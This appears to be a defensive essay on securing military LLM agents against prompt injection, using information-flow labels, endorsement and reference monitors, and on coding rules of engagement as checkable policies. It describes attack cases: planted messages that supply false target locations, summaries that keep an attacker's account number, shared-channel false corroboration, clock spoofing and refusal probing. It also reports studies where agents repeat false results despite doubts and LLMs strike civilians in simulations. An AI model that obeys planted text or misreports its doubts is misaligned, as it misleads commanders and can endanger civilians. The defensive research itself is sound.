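The test takes the higher probability for each drone and adds the results. For the first two rows this gives 60% + 38% = 98%, so a single set of probabilities could cover both, and the property holds. For the first and third rows it gives 60% + 66% = 126%. One set of probabilities cannot total more than 100%, so the planted text must have changed the choice. Garby and colleagues prove that every program in their language without endorsement passes this test. They call the property termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference.

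The proof also limits how far the visible results can differ. If u₁ and u₂ are the probabilities that each run fails to finish, the statistical distance between the two sets of results, which is half the sum of the differences, is at most

(u₁ + u₂) / 2

In the first two rows, the limit is 3% and the actual distance is 1%. If both runs always finish, the limit is zero and planted text cannot affect the trusted result.

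"Termination-insensitive" means that planted text may still affect whether a run finishes, and a run that the monitor stops counts as unfinished. The proof therefore offers no protection against an enemy who only wants to keep the drone on the ground.

The proof also assumes that the model answers according to fixed probabilities and that all data sources are part of the program. Garby and colleagues acknowledge the second assumption as a limitation because real tools are outside the program. Li and colleagues, who developed PACE, are more cautious and use probabilistic noninterference as a standard for comparison without claiming that PACE meets it. They explain that the property compares whole sets of possible runs, so no finite number of test runs can settle whether a system has it.

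### Endorsement as a step in the program

A brigade that never acted on untrusted reports would waste most of its intelligence. Endorsement lets it act on such a report by deliberately changing a value's label from untrusted to trusted. The LLMbda calculus makes endorsement a separate instruction, so a reviewer can search a program for every place it happens. This is much harder when exceptions are made by leaving gaps in the label tracking.

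Endorsing data changes only its integrity label. If an officer endorses CELL_ALL, which came from the patrols' secret reports and the residents' messages, it becomes trusted, but still only the brigade may read it. Garby and colleagues prove that confidentiality holds after any number of endorsements, whatever the enemy puts in the untrusted data. A mistaken endorsement can send a drone to the wrong field, but it cannot make a secret public through the flows that the labels track. An endorsement has no effect on integrity inside a branch that depends on untrusted data, because the control flow there is also untrusted.

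The proof does not specify who may endorse data. In the agent that Garby and colleagues tested, the planning model writes the endorsements into its program before it sees any untrusted data, so planted text cannot trigger one, but the model can still endorse too much. The only two successful attacks in their banking tests exploited the same endorsement. The user had told the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

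As in Prudentia, an endorsement can grant more than the officer intends, because a trusted value is trusted for every tool, including nominate_target. The brigade could prevent this by adding a level to the lattice, so that trusted ⊑ fit for reconnaissance ⊑ untrusted. The officer would endorse the location only to the middle level, which task_sensor accepts and nominate_target does not. The calculus works with any lattice, so its proofs would still apply.

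### When the labels are wrong

All of these guarantees assume that somebody labelled the data correctly at the start. Narisetty and colleagues found this step under-specified in every system they surveyed, and expect real deployments to fail there. Researchers have mostly avoided this problem in tests. To evaluate FIDES, Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark targeted it. This was reasonable for comparing designs, but a brigade does not know in advance which fields its enemy will use.

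A developer may also forget a label. Microsoft's release treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, and both defaults are wrong for a headquarters. If a signals officer connects a new feed of intercepted radio traffic and forgets to label it, the agent may act on whatever the enemy transmits and pass the intercepts on to anyone. Microsoft has asked users whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted. For military use, their data should count as both untrusted and secret, although the agent could then do little with a new feed until somebody labelled it.

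#### Text that the officer pastes in

Labels, like the action-selector pattern and fixed plans, can fail when an officer pastes enemy text into a request, because the software labels the enemy's words as the officer's. FIDES also treats the request as public by default. A brigade would have to change that default, because a request to watch a particular bridge is sensitive.

An input form could reduce this risk with a separate box for quoted material, which the software would label untrusted. It could also label anything the officer pastes according to the program it came from. Neither measure helps if the officer reads the message and types the location by hand. Retyping it amounts to an unrecorded endorsement, and the log will show the officer as the source.

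#### Summaries that lose track of who wrote what

Long tasks create a similar error even when the user does nothing to cause it. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so when a conversation approaches the limit, the software has a model summarise the earlier part and continues from the summary. Fei, Fei and colleagues (*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, 2026) recorded 1,108 automatic summaries in Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. In every case, the software inserted the summary as a message from the user.

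In one test of Progent, which derives an agent's permissions from the user's request, a user had already named the account for the rent, and an attacker's notice gave a different account number as ordinary data. When the user later asked the agent to pay the rent, Progent derived its policy from a summary and permitted payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with another. It never permitted this payment when it derived the policy from the user's own words.

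Better summaries would solve only part of the problem. The strongest models usually marked planted instructions as suspicious, but they rarely marked planted data, which looked like any other record. Fei and colleagues prove that a check based only on text can tell a forged record from a genuine one only as far as the two texts differ. Such a check cannot detect a forgery if the enemy copies the format of a patrol report exactly.

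The remedy keeps the user's words separate from the summary. The software cryptographically tags each message when the user sends it and copies it unchanged past every summary. The agent continues from the summary, but the program that sets its permissions reads only the tagged messages. That program also checks that the messages are complete and in order, so nobody can repeat an old order or drop a cancellation. If a check fails, the agent gets no permissions. With this remedy, no attacker's action succeeded in 40 attacked tasks. However, text that the user pastes in still counts as the user's own.

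A system with integrity labels would have to give the summary the join of the labels on everything that went into it. After the agent had spent a night reading residents' messages, its summary would be untrusted and it would need approval for most actions. One change Microsoft is considering would let labels weaken when the software summarises a conversation. This would make agents more useful, but the danger, as the rent experiment shows, is that an attacker's account number can survive in a summary that no longer shows where the number came from.

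#### Values that leave and come back

Labels can also get lost between systems. An agent might write a location into a shared spreadsheet that another program uses to build the morning briefing. If the spreadsheet does not store labels, the location appears in the next day's briefing and is treated as a staff document. Li and colleagues argue that agents regularly pass data through tools whose workings the label-tracking software cannot follow. As well as using labels, PACE compares each tool-call argument with the values it has already recorded and looks for copies of protected data, including some re-encoded forms. It would recognise the same grid reference, but could miss the location if someone had rewritten it as "the farm north of the bridge".

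The software can mislabel patrol reports in a more ordinary way. It labels a report's whole text trusted because the authenticated link shows that a patrol sent it, but the patrol may be repeating a farmer's claim that he saw a launcher behind his barn. Fei and colleagues recommend deciding field by field which parts of a trusted tool's output to trust, because the output may contain text that somebody else wrote. The brigade could give its report form separate fields for what the patrol saw and what it heard from others, and label the second untrusted. The labels would then depend on soldiers putting each sentence in the right field, even when writing in the dark after a long patrol.

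## False values that pass through permitted channels

Even if every patrol fills in its form correctly and every label is right, an enemy who writes one of the residents' messages can supply a value that a planned tool call will use, though they cannot add a call to the agent's plan. In the bridge request that value is a grid cell, and in other requests it might be a unit's name or a time.

All the designs so far share this limit. Wherever the policy accepts a value from outside, the enemy may have written it.

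### The value inside an authorised call

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the simplest case, a calendar assistant in which planted text cannot add a step to the plan but can change the email sent to the user's boss. They find the same weakness in an email assistant with separate planning and reading models. The reading model drafts the reply, and the software sends it without showing it to the planning model. An attacker could make the draft ask a coworker to ignore a security alert. A rule that only colleagues may receive such emails would stop a leak to outsiders but would allow this message, because it goes to a colleague.

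An attacker can plant a false value instead of an order. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep data between requests, describes a bank transfer that follows the user's intended steps but goes to an account the attacker chose. In an example from *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a user asks an agent to pay a colleague half the cost of a team dinner. A planted "Correction" changes the recorded total, so the agent pays the colleague the wrong amount.

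At the bridge, a resident's message can likewise falsely place the launcher in an empty field inside the permitted square, and the reference monitor allows the flight. The message can also give a false time. If it says the launcher will cross at 06:00 and the launcher crosses at 04:00, the drone arrives two hours late.

Target nomination can fail in the same way, with worse results. Suppose the commander authorises the agent to nominate any launcher it finds inside the square, as long as no friendly unit is near. A planted message can identify a farmhouse as a launcher's location. A planted false report that a friendly company has left a wood can lead the agent to stop treating the wood as occupied. In both cases the agent stays within its authority, and only the staff who review its nominations can prevent a strike.

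Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, measured how often agents accept false values. They wrote 78 tasks in which the attacker replaced a correct value with a false one of the same type, such as a lookalike email address or a malicious copy of a program. Attacks on unprotected agents succeeded in 43.6% of the tasks with one model, counting a task if any of three attempts succeeded, and in 38.5% with another model in a single run. Requiring answers in a declared form does not help, because the false value also has that form. In a separate set of ten hard tasks, Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack, while Claude Sonnet 5 twice sent a sales report to an impersonator.

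The tests of reference monitors provide little evidence about this kind of attack. Narisetty and colleagues did not test an attack that uses only actions the policy already allows, and they name this as the next study to run.

### Origin, truth and authority

At the bridge, three questions about a value have independent answers: who could have written it (origin), whether it is correct (truth), and whether the agent may take this action with it (authority). Discussions of these attacks often conflate them.

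| Case | Who could have written the location? | Is it true? | May the agent nominate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patrol sees the launcher, and the commander has authorised nominations | The brigade | Yes | Yes |
| A patrol sees a wooden decoy, and the commander has authorised nominations | The brigade | No | Yes |
| A patrol sees the launcher, but the officer asked only for a drone | The brigade | Yes | No |
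| A resident reports the launcher honestly | Anyone | Yes | No |
| The enemy plants a false sighting | Anyone | No | No |

An integrity label records only where data came from. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) proposes a defence that checks which tool supplied each argument, but notes that the check still passes if an attacker corrupts a trusted tool's own data, because the value comes from the expected tool. Integrity labels have the same limitation. For example, false satellite-navigation signals could shift the position in a patrol's report, and the report would still correctly be labelled trusted.

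Intelligence staffs already judge the source of a report separately from the information in it. Under the grading system that NATO forces use, often called the Admiralty code, an analyst gives each report a letter from A to F for the reliability of the source and a number from 1 to 6 for the credibility of the information. A doubtful claim from a completely reliable patrol gets A4. A label that marks data only as trusted or untrusted cannot record credibility separately.

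Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, add a useful refinement called standing, which is whether the source is entitled to make a claim about the subject. In their experiment, an agent had to choose between two software packages, and the description of one falsely claimed that the other was no longer being developed. The agent chose the package with the false description in all 72 cases. Labeling each description as its publisher's own claim made no difference, and the attack still worked in 69 cases when the false claim carried a valid digital signature.

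Software can check whether a publisher has standing to make a claim without checking whether the claim is true. The registry records who owns each package, so software can remove a publisher's claims about other publishers' packages. On thirteen further agents, this cut the attack's success rate from 50.7% to 10.3%.

A brigade could apply the same rule to its own forces, so that only the company in the wood, or its headquarters, could report that the company had left. The rule helps much less with the launcher, because no friendly unit is the authority on where the enemy's equipment is.

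### Four ways to endorse a value

A brigade that wants to act on an untrusted location has to endorse it, and the endorsement is only as reliable as the reason for it. Seip and colleagues require that the value under test cannot influence the test. A component that has not seen the value works out from trusted sources what it should be, and an ordinary program then compares the two. The attacker can make the comparison fail but cannot get a value of their choosing through. This requirement rules out asking a second model whether a location looks right, because that model would see the value it is judging.

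#### A trusted sensor

A cheap drone flight over the reported cell can provide the evidence for a later nomination. But the enemy chose that cell and may have placed a wooden decoy launcher there.

A ground radar that sweeps the whole square regardless of the reports comes closer to meeting the requirement. Software could list every vehicle the radar has picked up in the last two minutes and check whether one is within 300 metres of the reported cell. However, the radar might not distinguish a launcher from a lorry, so this independent check would provide little detail, and the brigade could get more only by looking at a place the enemy picked.

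An agent's reports are harder to check when the agent also controls the sensors. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that maintains a picture of the sea around a naval task group. The agent decides which radars and aircraft to query, so it partly determines how complete the picture is, and people would use that same picture to check the agent.

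#### Independent corroboration

Suppose two residents report the launcher in the same place, and the enemy falsifies each message with probability 0.1. If the messages are independent, the probability that both are false is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

Now suppose both residents also follow the same local news channel. With probability 0.05, the enemy has planted a false sighting there, and both residents repeat it. Both messages are false if the channel is false, or if the channel is sound and the enemy has falsified each message separately:

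0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0595

The result is about 0.06, six times the independent figure. More residents hardly help.

| Matching messages | Probability that all are false, if independent | Probability that all are false, with the shared channel |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0595 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0510 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0501 |

With the shared channel, the probability cannot fall below 0.05. One report from a source independent of the channel lowers it more than any number of additional residents would. If that report is also false with probability 0.1, adding it to the original two lowers the probability from 0.0595 to about 0.006.

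An officer who receives two matching messages needs to know how likely the location is to be false. If false messages always match each other and never match a true one, the probability is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.81), or 1.2%, for independent messages. With the shared channel, it is 0.0595 / (0.0595 + 0.7695), or 7.2%.

An enemy who learns that the brigade acts on two matching reports will send two, so these calculations are wrong to treat the enemy as a source of random error. It is sounder to count how many separate things the enemy would have had to corrupt. Here, one news channel would have been enough.

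Labels that list possible writers can help with this, because software can refuse to count two reports as independent when their lists overlap. But the lists cover only what happened inside the brigade's system, so they would not show that two residents follow the same channel.

Agents can also create false corroboration themselves. In the hypothetical naval case of Richard and colleagues, the agent passes its inferences to the next watch without distinguishing them from its observations. A brigade's agent could infer the presence of a launcher from a resident's message one night, then find both the message and the inference the next morning and count them as two sources.

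#### Bounds and plausibility checks

A program can reject a location in the middle of the river, a time in the past or a unit that does not exist. It can also check a location against earlier sightings. If a trusted source saw the launcher four minutes ago and the launcher drives at 30 km/h, it can be at most 2 km away. A circle of that radius covers about 1,260 cells, compared with 10,000 in the permitted square.

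This check stops careless errors and crude lies, but 1,260 cells still give an enemy who knows the rule many empty fields to choose from. The check can also reject a true report if the earlier sighting was wrong.

When a field has only a few possible values, a designer may accept any of them. An email agent in *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby et al., 2026) does this with a short list of tags. That is reasonable for email tags, but not for a field that can put a building on the strike list.

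#### A named officer

An officer can endorse one value for one stated use, and the log can record who endorsed it and on what evidence. The endorsement adds protection only if the officer consults a source the agent did not, such as the patrol nearest the field. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that even a vigilant user can miss a subtle attack without detailed information about where each part of a proposed action came from.

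Each value also has to keep a record of why it was endorsed, or that it wasn't. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, had language models approve or refuse risky actions, each accompanied by a note marked "unverified" saying the action was authorised. Removing the "unverified" label raised one model's approval rate from 5% to 60% and another's from 9% to 98%.

A note's marking that a claim is unverified can disappear without an attack. When five models shortened such notes for storage, they dropped the marking from 36% to 90% of them, depending on the model. Instructing the approving models to reject unverified claims did not work reliably, because some still approved them and others refused legitimate requests. Hu recommends storing the status as a separate field that stays attached to the claim. Most of the models were small, and the study does not cover human approvers, but an officer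 who reads "launcher at the farm" also cannot tell that a model has dropped the word "possibly".

### Is this ordinary military deception?

A defender of these designs could reply that a false location in a report is an old problem, and that an agent which can only be lied to is no worse off than any headquarters. The argument has four premises:

1. Enemies have always planted false information for staffs to find.
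2. A false value does the same thing to an agent as to a staff officer.
3. Staffs have working methods for dealing with deception.
4. Those methods still work when an agent reads the reports and acts on them.

Enemies have always planted false information. A plain lie affects an agent and an officer in the same way, but planted text can also make a model misreport what a genuine patrol wrote, which it cannot do to a human reader. Using a separate quarantined model to read each report removes most of this difference.

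Staffs try to detect deception by grading sources, cross-checking and asking why a document was so easy to find. The methods fail often enough that deception is still worth the trouble. The argument depends most on whether these methods still work when an agent replaces the staff. They may not, because an agent works faster and at a larger scale, and no human reads the material.

#### Speed

Suppose a second patrol contradicts the false sighting after eight minutes. An agent that assigns a drone within one minute has already sent it, while a staff that needs fifteen minutes receives the correction first and never sends one. Richard and colleagues warn that when agents pass work to other agents, a failure takes less time to affect the picture commanders use.

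Speed also helps the defender, because an agent can query ten sources while a clerk is still calling the first. For a drone flight, the two effects may cancel out, since the officer can turn the drone round. A strike or a warning to another brigade can't be taken back in this way. A compulsory delay before these actions would restore the staff's eight minutes, but strikes would sometimes miss a launcher that moves.

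#### Scale

If twenty brigades use the same model and policy, a false report sent to all of them may lead them to make the same mistake within a minute, whereas human staffs would react in different ways and some would doubt the report.

Louck and colleagues found that the success rate of their false claim ranged from 0% to 100% across eight released model versions. A force that standardises on one model could therefore be immune to a particular lie or completely open to it, and if the model is open-weight, an enemy can test it in advance to find out which. Using several models would spread the risk but complicate testing.

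#### The analyst who would have noticed

Agents often repeat false information even when they have reason to doubt it. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) replaced the right answer in web search results with a plausible false one. Across 14 models, the agents gave the false answer in 68.0% of cases. When a model had answered a question correctly without searching, it still switched to the false answer 56.4% of the time. In a smaller test of four stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, the agents gave the false answer about half the time.

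In some of the reasoning traces, the model questioned the search result and wrote down the right answer, but still gave the user the false one, usually without a warning. Instructing the agents to verify results helped, with little loss of accuracy when the results were correct.

People also believe false search results, so the study does not show that agents are more gullible than analysts. But isolation removes some of the cues that would make an analyst suspicious, because few of the oddities in a report fit the form that reaches the planning model.

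A human who doubts a target may also fail to prevent a mistaken strike. In May 1999, an American bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which the CIA had mistaken for a Yugoslav military supply agency. The CIA's director, George Tenet, told Congress that none of the databases for validating targets held the embassy's correct location. One intelligence officer had doubted the target and raised his concerns by telephone, but the strike went ahead. The databases failed together, without any deception, because they shared the same gap.

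The comparison with ordinary deception therefore holds for the harm but only partly for the defence. A headquarters keeps most of its old protection if an analyst still reads the original reports and it delays actions it cannot reverse. If it uses the agent to replace the analyst and remove the delay, it loses that protection even when the isolation works perfectly.

### When strict rules leave nothing to act on

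A brigade could avoid all this by refusing to act on any value that an enemy might have influenced. An agent could still use orders, maps and fuel returns to plan resupply or recharge the drones. Almost everything the brigade knows about the enemy would be off limits, including pictures from its own cameras.

Even in office work, strict endorsement rules out many tasks. On a benchmark of web tasks without attacks, Seip and colleagues' protected agent completed about 50%, while an unprotected one completed more than 90%. Part of the loss came from tasks that depended on information that could not be verified. For example, if a user asks for a laptop that meets some condition, the seller's page is often the only source of that information.

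Some other tasks were possible only because the designers treated the code-hosting site GitHub as a trusted reference, although the public can write there. An office agent can also check a colleague's address in a contact book. A brigade has no comparable list of enemy launchers, so it should expect a larger loss.

How strictly to require confirmation depends on the action. Suppose a brigade receives 100 sightings, 90 true and 10 false. An independent second source confirms 30% of the true ones in time and wrongly confirms 10% of the false ones.

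| Rule | True sightings acted on | False sightings acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Act on one report | 90 | 10 |
| Require an independent second source | 27 | 1 |

Acting on one report is clearly better for drone flights, because the brigade gets 63 more looks at a launcher in exchange for nine more wasted flights. For strikes, hitting nine more wrong buildings would be intolerable. Under a sensible policy, an untrusted location is enough to send a drone inside the square, but it can be used for a nomination only after an independent source and a named officer have both confirmed it.

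Each additional requirement also gives the enemy something to attack. Seip and colleagues' design lets an attacker block an endorsement but not force one, which is acceptable in an office. But if a nomination needs both the radar and the patrol, jamming either one protects the launcher. Narisetty and colleagues call tasks that must act on untrusted content the deepest open problem in this field, and note that there is no principled account of which of these tasks can be made secure.

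## Writing rules of engagement and delegated authority as machine-checked policies

It is easy to state in English that an independent source and a named officer must confirm a location before the agent nominates it, but the reference monitor needs that rule in a form software can check. Armed forces already have much of the raw material in writing. Rules of engagement are directives that set out when, where and against whom a force may fight. Delegated authority is the decision-making power that a senior commander passes down to a junior one. Both are written for people to interpret, so turning them into a policy is legal work as well as programming.

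### Where the rules come from

In the United States, the Secretary of Defense approves standing rules of engagement, and commanders below add their own for a region, an operation or a mission. According to the *Operational Law Handbook 2020*, which the US Army wrote for its lawyers, these rules come from the law of war, national policy and the needs of the mission. In one of its examples, a task force commander receives no limit on artillery fire at unobserved targets and decides to restrict it for the units below.

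The Joint Chiefs of Staff require each commander's rules to comply with those of senior commanders. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), written for any nation to use, similarly allows commanders to restrict the rules they receive but not to authorise their forces to exceed them.

A senior commander can also retain a rule, which means nobody may use it without that commander's approval. The approval can cover one case, or a stated period, area or mission. Retained rules are close to what software needs because they already specify a role, a scope and an end.

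Other limits come from outside the rules of engagement. The US handbook tells lawyers to keep tactics and boundary lines out of the rules, because these belong in the operations order. No-strike lists and limits on civilian harm may be in a separate targeting directive. A brigade has to assemble its policy from all of these documents, which different people write and update at different times.

The two handbooks also differ on actions that the rules do not mention. Cole and colleagues use a restrictive approach, in which commanders have no authority for such actions, apart from self-defence. US rules are generally permissive for commanders in the field, who may use any available weapon or tactic unless a superior has restricted it. A monitor that refuses by default fits the restrictive approach. Under the permissive approach, a word-for-word translation would forbid many actions that the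 rules implicitly allow, so the brigade has to write out those permissions. Doing so is a new command decision, but a sensible one, because the permissive default relies on a trained commander's judgment.

### The parts of a policy

| Part | What it fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Who is acting, and for whom | The agent, for an officer on the fires staff |
| Action | Which tool | nominate_target |
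| Arguments | The values passed to the tool | A location and a target type |
| Labels | Where each value came from | Trusted, from a patrol |
| Conditions | What else must hold | A current approval from the commander |
| Default | What happens if no rule permits the call | Refuse |

Some rules of engagement took this form long before language-model agents existed. Many of the model rules by Cole and colleagues contain the word "SPECIFY" where the drafter fills in an area, a distance or a group of people. In the series on identifying targets, the drafter can require visual identification, alone or with a chosen number of other means, such as thermal imaging or a radar track's behaviour. Another rule in that series forbids using information from named sources to identify a target, which is in effect an integrity rule.

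Coding a rule can also make it more binding. Cole and colleagues note that rules of engagement are lawful commands in some countries and only guidance in others. A monitor blocks calls that violate a coded rule in either case, so a country that codes its guidance turns it into a command for the agent.

### Three groups of rules

How much software can do with a rule depends on what someone must know to apply it.

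| Group | Examples | What the monitor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Directly checkable | Area, time window, weapon type, approving role, no-strike list | The call, a clock and stored lists |
| Checkable if a trusted source supplies a fact | Positive identification, distance to friendly troops | A fact the enemy could not have written |
| Dependent on judgment | Proportionality, hostile intent | A person's decision |

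A rule against nominating anything within 500 metres of a listed hospital belongs to the first group. The monitor measures the distance from the proposed location to each listed hospital and refuses the nomination if any is within 500 metres. The rule can still fail if a hospital has moved and nobody has updated the list.

The monitor cannot verify positive identification, meaning reasonable certainty that a target is what the force thinks it is. It can check whether a patrol reported a launcher, but not whether the patrol was right. Many such facts also come with a probability. Suppose a rule forbids nominations when friendly troops are in either of two nearby buildings, and software estimates the chances at 45% and 25%. A monitor that counts anything under 50% as "no" would treat both buildings as empty. If the two estimates are independent, the chance that at least one building is occupied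 is 1 − 0.55 × 0.75, or about 59%. It rises to 70% if the troops are never in both at once.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) uses the same two probabilities in an example about leaked company data. Its monitor carries them through the whole chain of tool calls and calculates an upper limit on the chance of a violation, which holds however the errors are related. It then compares that limit with a single threshold for the whole policy. A brigade would set the threshold far below 50% for a policy that protects friendly troops.

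The method assumes that an attacker cannot affect how often the estimates are wrong. Solko-Breslin and colleagues justify this assumption for tools that take input only from trusted sources or are robust to an attacker's changes, but they leave testing it to others. An enemy who uses camouflage and decoys violates it.

Proportionality belongs to the third group. The law prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the anticipated concrete and direct military advantage. Hostile intent, which in both handbooks means a threat of imminent force, is equally hard to code. Cole and colleagues list possible signs, such as aiming a weapon or closing to firing range, but say that no checklist can determine whether hostile intent exists. The US handbook adds that "imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate.

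Cole and colleagues' model checklist has ten questions to answer before an attack may go ahead. The answers to three can be looked up: whether the rules authorize the attack, whether the target is on a no-strike or restricted list, and whether the orders permit any harm to civilians or their property. Two require someone to supply facts: whether the attack is expected to cause such harm and whether civilians have been warned. The other five require judgment, such as whether another target would offer the same advantage at less risk.

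A commander can move part of a question out of the third group by setting a stricter limit than the law requires. For example, the same handbook describes forbidding any attack with foreseeable collateral damage, or any attack expected to harm a specified number of people. The monitor can then compare an estimate with that limit. Someone still has to produce the estimate, and the brigade gives up some attacks that the law would allow.

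Leaving these questions to the agent's model would be a poor alternative. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 as the decision-makers. All three targeted civilian objects. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90. These general-purpose models have since been superseded, and Drinkall does not claim that the results predict how military-adapted systems would behave. The gap between the models still matters because a force that changed its agent's model would also change how the agent judged targets.

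### A policy for nominate_target

The policy below combines the first two groups and leaves the third to the commander. It does not determine whether a strike would be lawful.

```
POLICY nominate_target, serial 14 (replaces 13)
Valid today, 06:00 to 18:00

REFUSE unless every line holds:
1. The request came from an officer on the fires staff.
2. target_type is "launcher".
3. location is inside the brigade's area.
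4. location is over 500 m from everything on the no-strike list.
5. location is labelled trusted, or a named officer has
   endorsed it for nomination.
6. The ground radar has shown a vehicle within 300 m of
   location in the last 2 minutes.
7. An approval exists that
     - the brigade commander signed,
     - covers this target type and this location,
     - is under 30 minutes old, and
     - nobody has withdrawn.
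8. The agent has made fewer than 6 nominations today.
```

Line 7 refers to a record that the commander signs cryptographically and that the agent cannot write to. A sentence in a report claiming that the commander has approved has no effect. In all three cases below, an officer on the fires staff makes the request.

| Case | Lines that fail | Result | What was there |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 10:05, a resident's message tells the agent to nominate a farmhouse, and the agent obeys | 5, 6 and 7 | Refused | A family |
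| At 10:20, a patrol reports a launcher, the radar shows a vehicle, and the commander approved at 10:10 | None | Allowed | A launcher |
| At 11:00, a patrol reports a launcher in heavy rain, the radar shows a vehicle, and the commander approved at 10:50 | None | Allowed | A farmer's lorry loaded with irrigation pipes |

In the first case, the enemy controls the agent completely but gains nothing. The third case involves no enemy. The patrol made an honest mistake, the radar cannot tell a lorry from a launcher, and the commander relied on both. The monitor enforced every line of the policy correctly and still added a farmer to the list that staff review for strikes.

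The brigade could add a line to the policy requiring a second visual identification. It would then mistake fewer lorries for launchers but, as is usual with extra confirmation, miss a few real launchers.

### Conflict, expiry and change

#### When two rules disagree

Suppose a division permits nominations anywhere in a brigade's area, and the brigade forbids them near a refugee route. Each level may narrow the rules but not widen them, so the monitor should allow a call only if every level permits it. Progent's layers instead let a higher level's permission override a lower level's prohibition.

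This method settles any conflict between a permission and a prohibition, but not between two duties. Suppose an agent has orders to warn a neighbouring unit of any launcher and to send nothing during radio silence. If it detects a launcher during radio silence, it must break one of the orders. Refusing to transmit keeps the radio silent but leaves the neighbouring unit unwarned. Whoever writes the policy has to find such conflicts in advance and decide which duty comes first.

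#### Approvals that run out

If the agent nominates a real launcher at 10:41 and the approval from 10:10 has expired, the monitor denies the request, and the launcher may fire while an officer looks for the commander. A longer approval would avoid this delay, but a village that was empty at 10:10 may be full of refugees by noon.

The monitor also checks each call only when it is made. A nomination it accepts at 10:20 may still be on the staff's list at 14:00, long after the approval lapsed. The checklist by Cole and colleagues ends with a duty to keep monitoring and to reassess if circumstances change, so each nomination should carry its own expiry time and drop off the list unless someone renews it. The clock also needs protection, because many military systems take the time from satellite-navigation signals, and an enemy who can fake those could make an expired approval appear valid.

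Line 8 is a running total, and *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a finer one. Each tool call gets a score from 0 to 1 for how irreversible it is, and the agent must stop for human authorisation when the sum reaches a budget set by the commander. In a worked scenario, eight drones watching a river crossing have a budget of 5 each and 25 in total, so all eight must stop once five have used their full budgets. The scenario's numbers are invented, and it does not test the method. Choosing the scores takes military judgment, and an enemy can use up the budget by planting false sightings.

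#### Amendments in the field

Rules change quickly, especially in the first days of an operation. The US handbook advises lawyers to go back through message traffic for amendments they have missed, and to print an "as of" date on the cards that soldiers carry. Serial numbers let software find missed amendments automatically. If a monitor holding serial 14 receives serial 16, it detects that 15 is missing and can refuse nominations until 15 arrives. An enemy can still hide a new restriction by jamming the link so that neither it nor any later message gets through, which is one reason for the policy to lapse at 18:00.

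Cole and colleagues provide standard messages for requesting, authorising and implementing a change. An agent could safely draft the request. The authorisation, like the approval in line 7, has to reach the monitor by a route that the agent cannot write to. A local commander's restriction can take effect at once, but a wider permission needs approval from the level of command that owns the rule. US commanders must also notify the Secretary of Defense when they restrict rules that the Secretary approved.

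#### Self-defence

Under US rules of engagement, limits on the mission never restrict a commander's right and obligation to defend the unit. The obvious way to code this is an exception that suspends the policy's other rules when the unit is under attack. That exception would be the most valuable part of the policy for an enemy to target, because planting a false report of an attack would be enough to suspend those rules.

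The better policy omits the exception and lets the officer act without the agent. The officer can call for fire by radio as before, and the monitor governs only what the agent does. This stops working when people can't act without the agent, either because the brigade has disbanded the staff who answered the radio or because, in network defence, an attack may finish before a person has read the alert. In network defence, the brigade would have to approve a few defensive actions in advance and accept that an enemy can trigger them.

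#### Coalition partners

Allies may define self-defence differently, have signed different treaties and tolerate different levels of civilian harm. Cole and colleagues advise against applying every partner's restrictions to everyone, though that would be simple to code. They prefer negotiation and, where differences remain, a table showing each nation's rules.

The monitor can use such a table if `nominate_target` takes one more argument, the nation whose forces would carry out the strike. If one ally accepts target identifications from any partner and another accepts only its own, the same location could go on the first ally's list but not the second's. US forces follow their own rules while they wait for higher authority to resolve an inconsistency.

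Refusals can leak the rules behind them. Real rules of engagement are generally classified, and a nation may not be free to share them with its allies. If the monitor reports to a foreign officer that line 4 failed, the officer can try again 100 metres further away and work out the distance the rule sets in a few attempts. The monitor could instead return only a refusal and a reference number that a cleared officer can look up.

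### Who signs the translation

Under the US handbook, lawyers play a large part in drafting rules of engagement, but commanders are ultimately responsible for them. The same should apply to the coded version, so commanders would have to sign policies that few of them can read.

An experiment presented in 2013 suggests that programmers cannot settle the meaning of a rule alone, even one as simple as a speed limit. Researchers, including several from the US Military Academy, gave 52 programmers the same record of a car's speed and asked them to write software that issued speeding tickets. Programs that followed the letter of the law issued hundreds of tickets on average, while those that followed its intent issued one or two.

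In a workable procedure, three people would sign each version of the policy. The lawyer would confirm that the readable policy matches the orders, the engineer would confirm that the code matches the readable policy, and the commander would accept the result. They would also need test cases that all three understand. The Army already trains soldiers with staged encounters in which role players approach a checkpoint calmly, grow agitated and perhaps open fire. Lawyers could write similar cases for nominate_target, each with its expected answer, and the engineer could run them whenever the policy changed.

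### Earlier encodings of military law

The closest predecessor of this kind of policy is the ethical governor, a program for armed robots that Ronald Arkin and his students built at Georgia Tech. Arkin proposed the wider project to the US Army Research Office in 2006, according to Communications of the ACM. The governor reviews each action a robot chooses before the robot carries it out, according to Just Security's *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, which summarizes Arkin's 2009 book. A reference monitor reviews an agent's tool calls in the same way.

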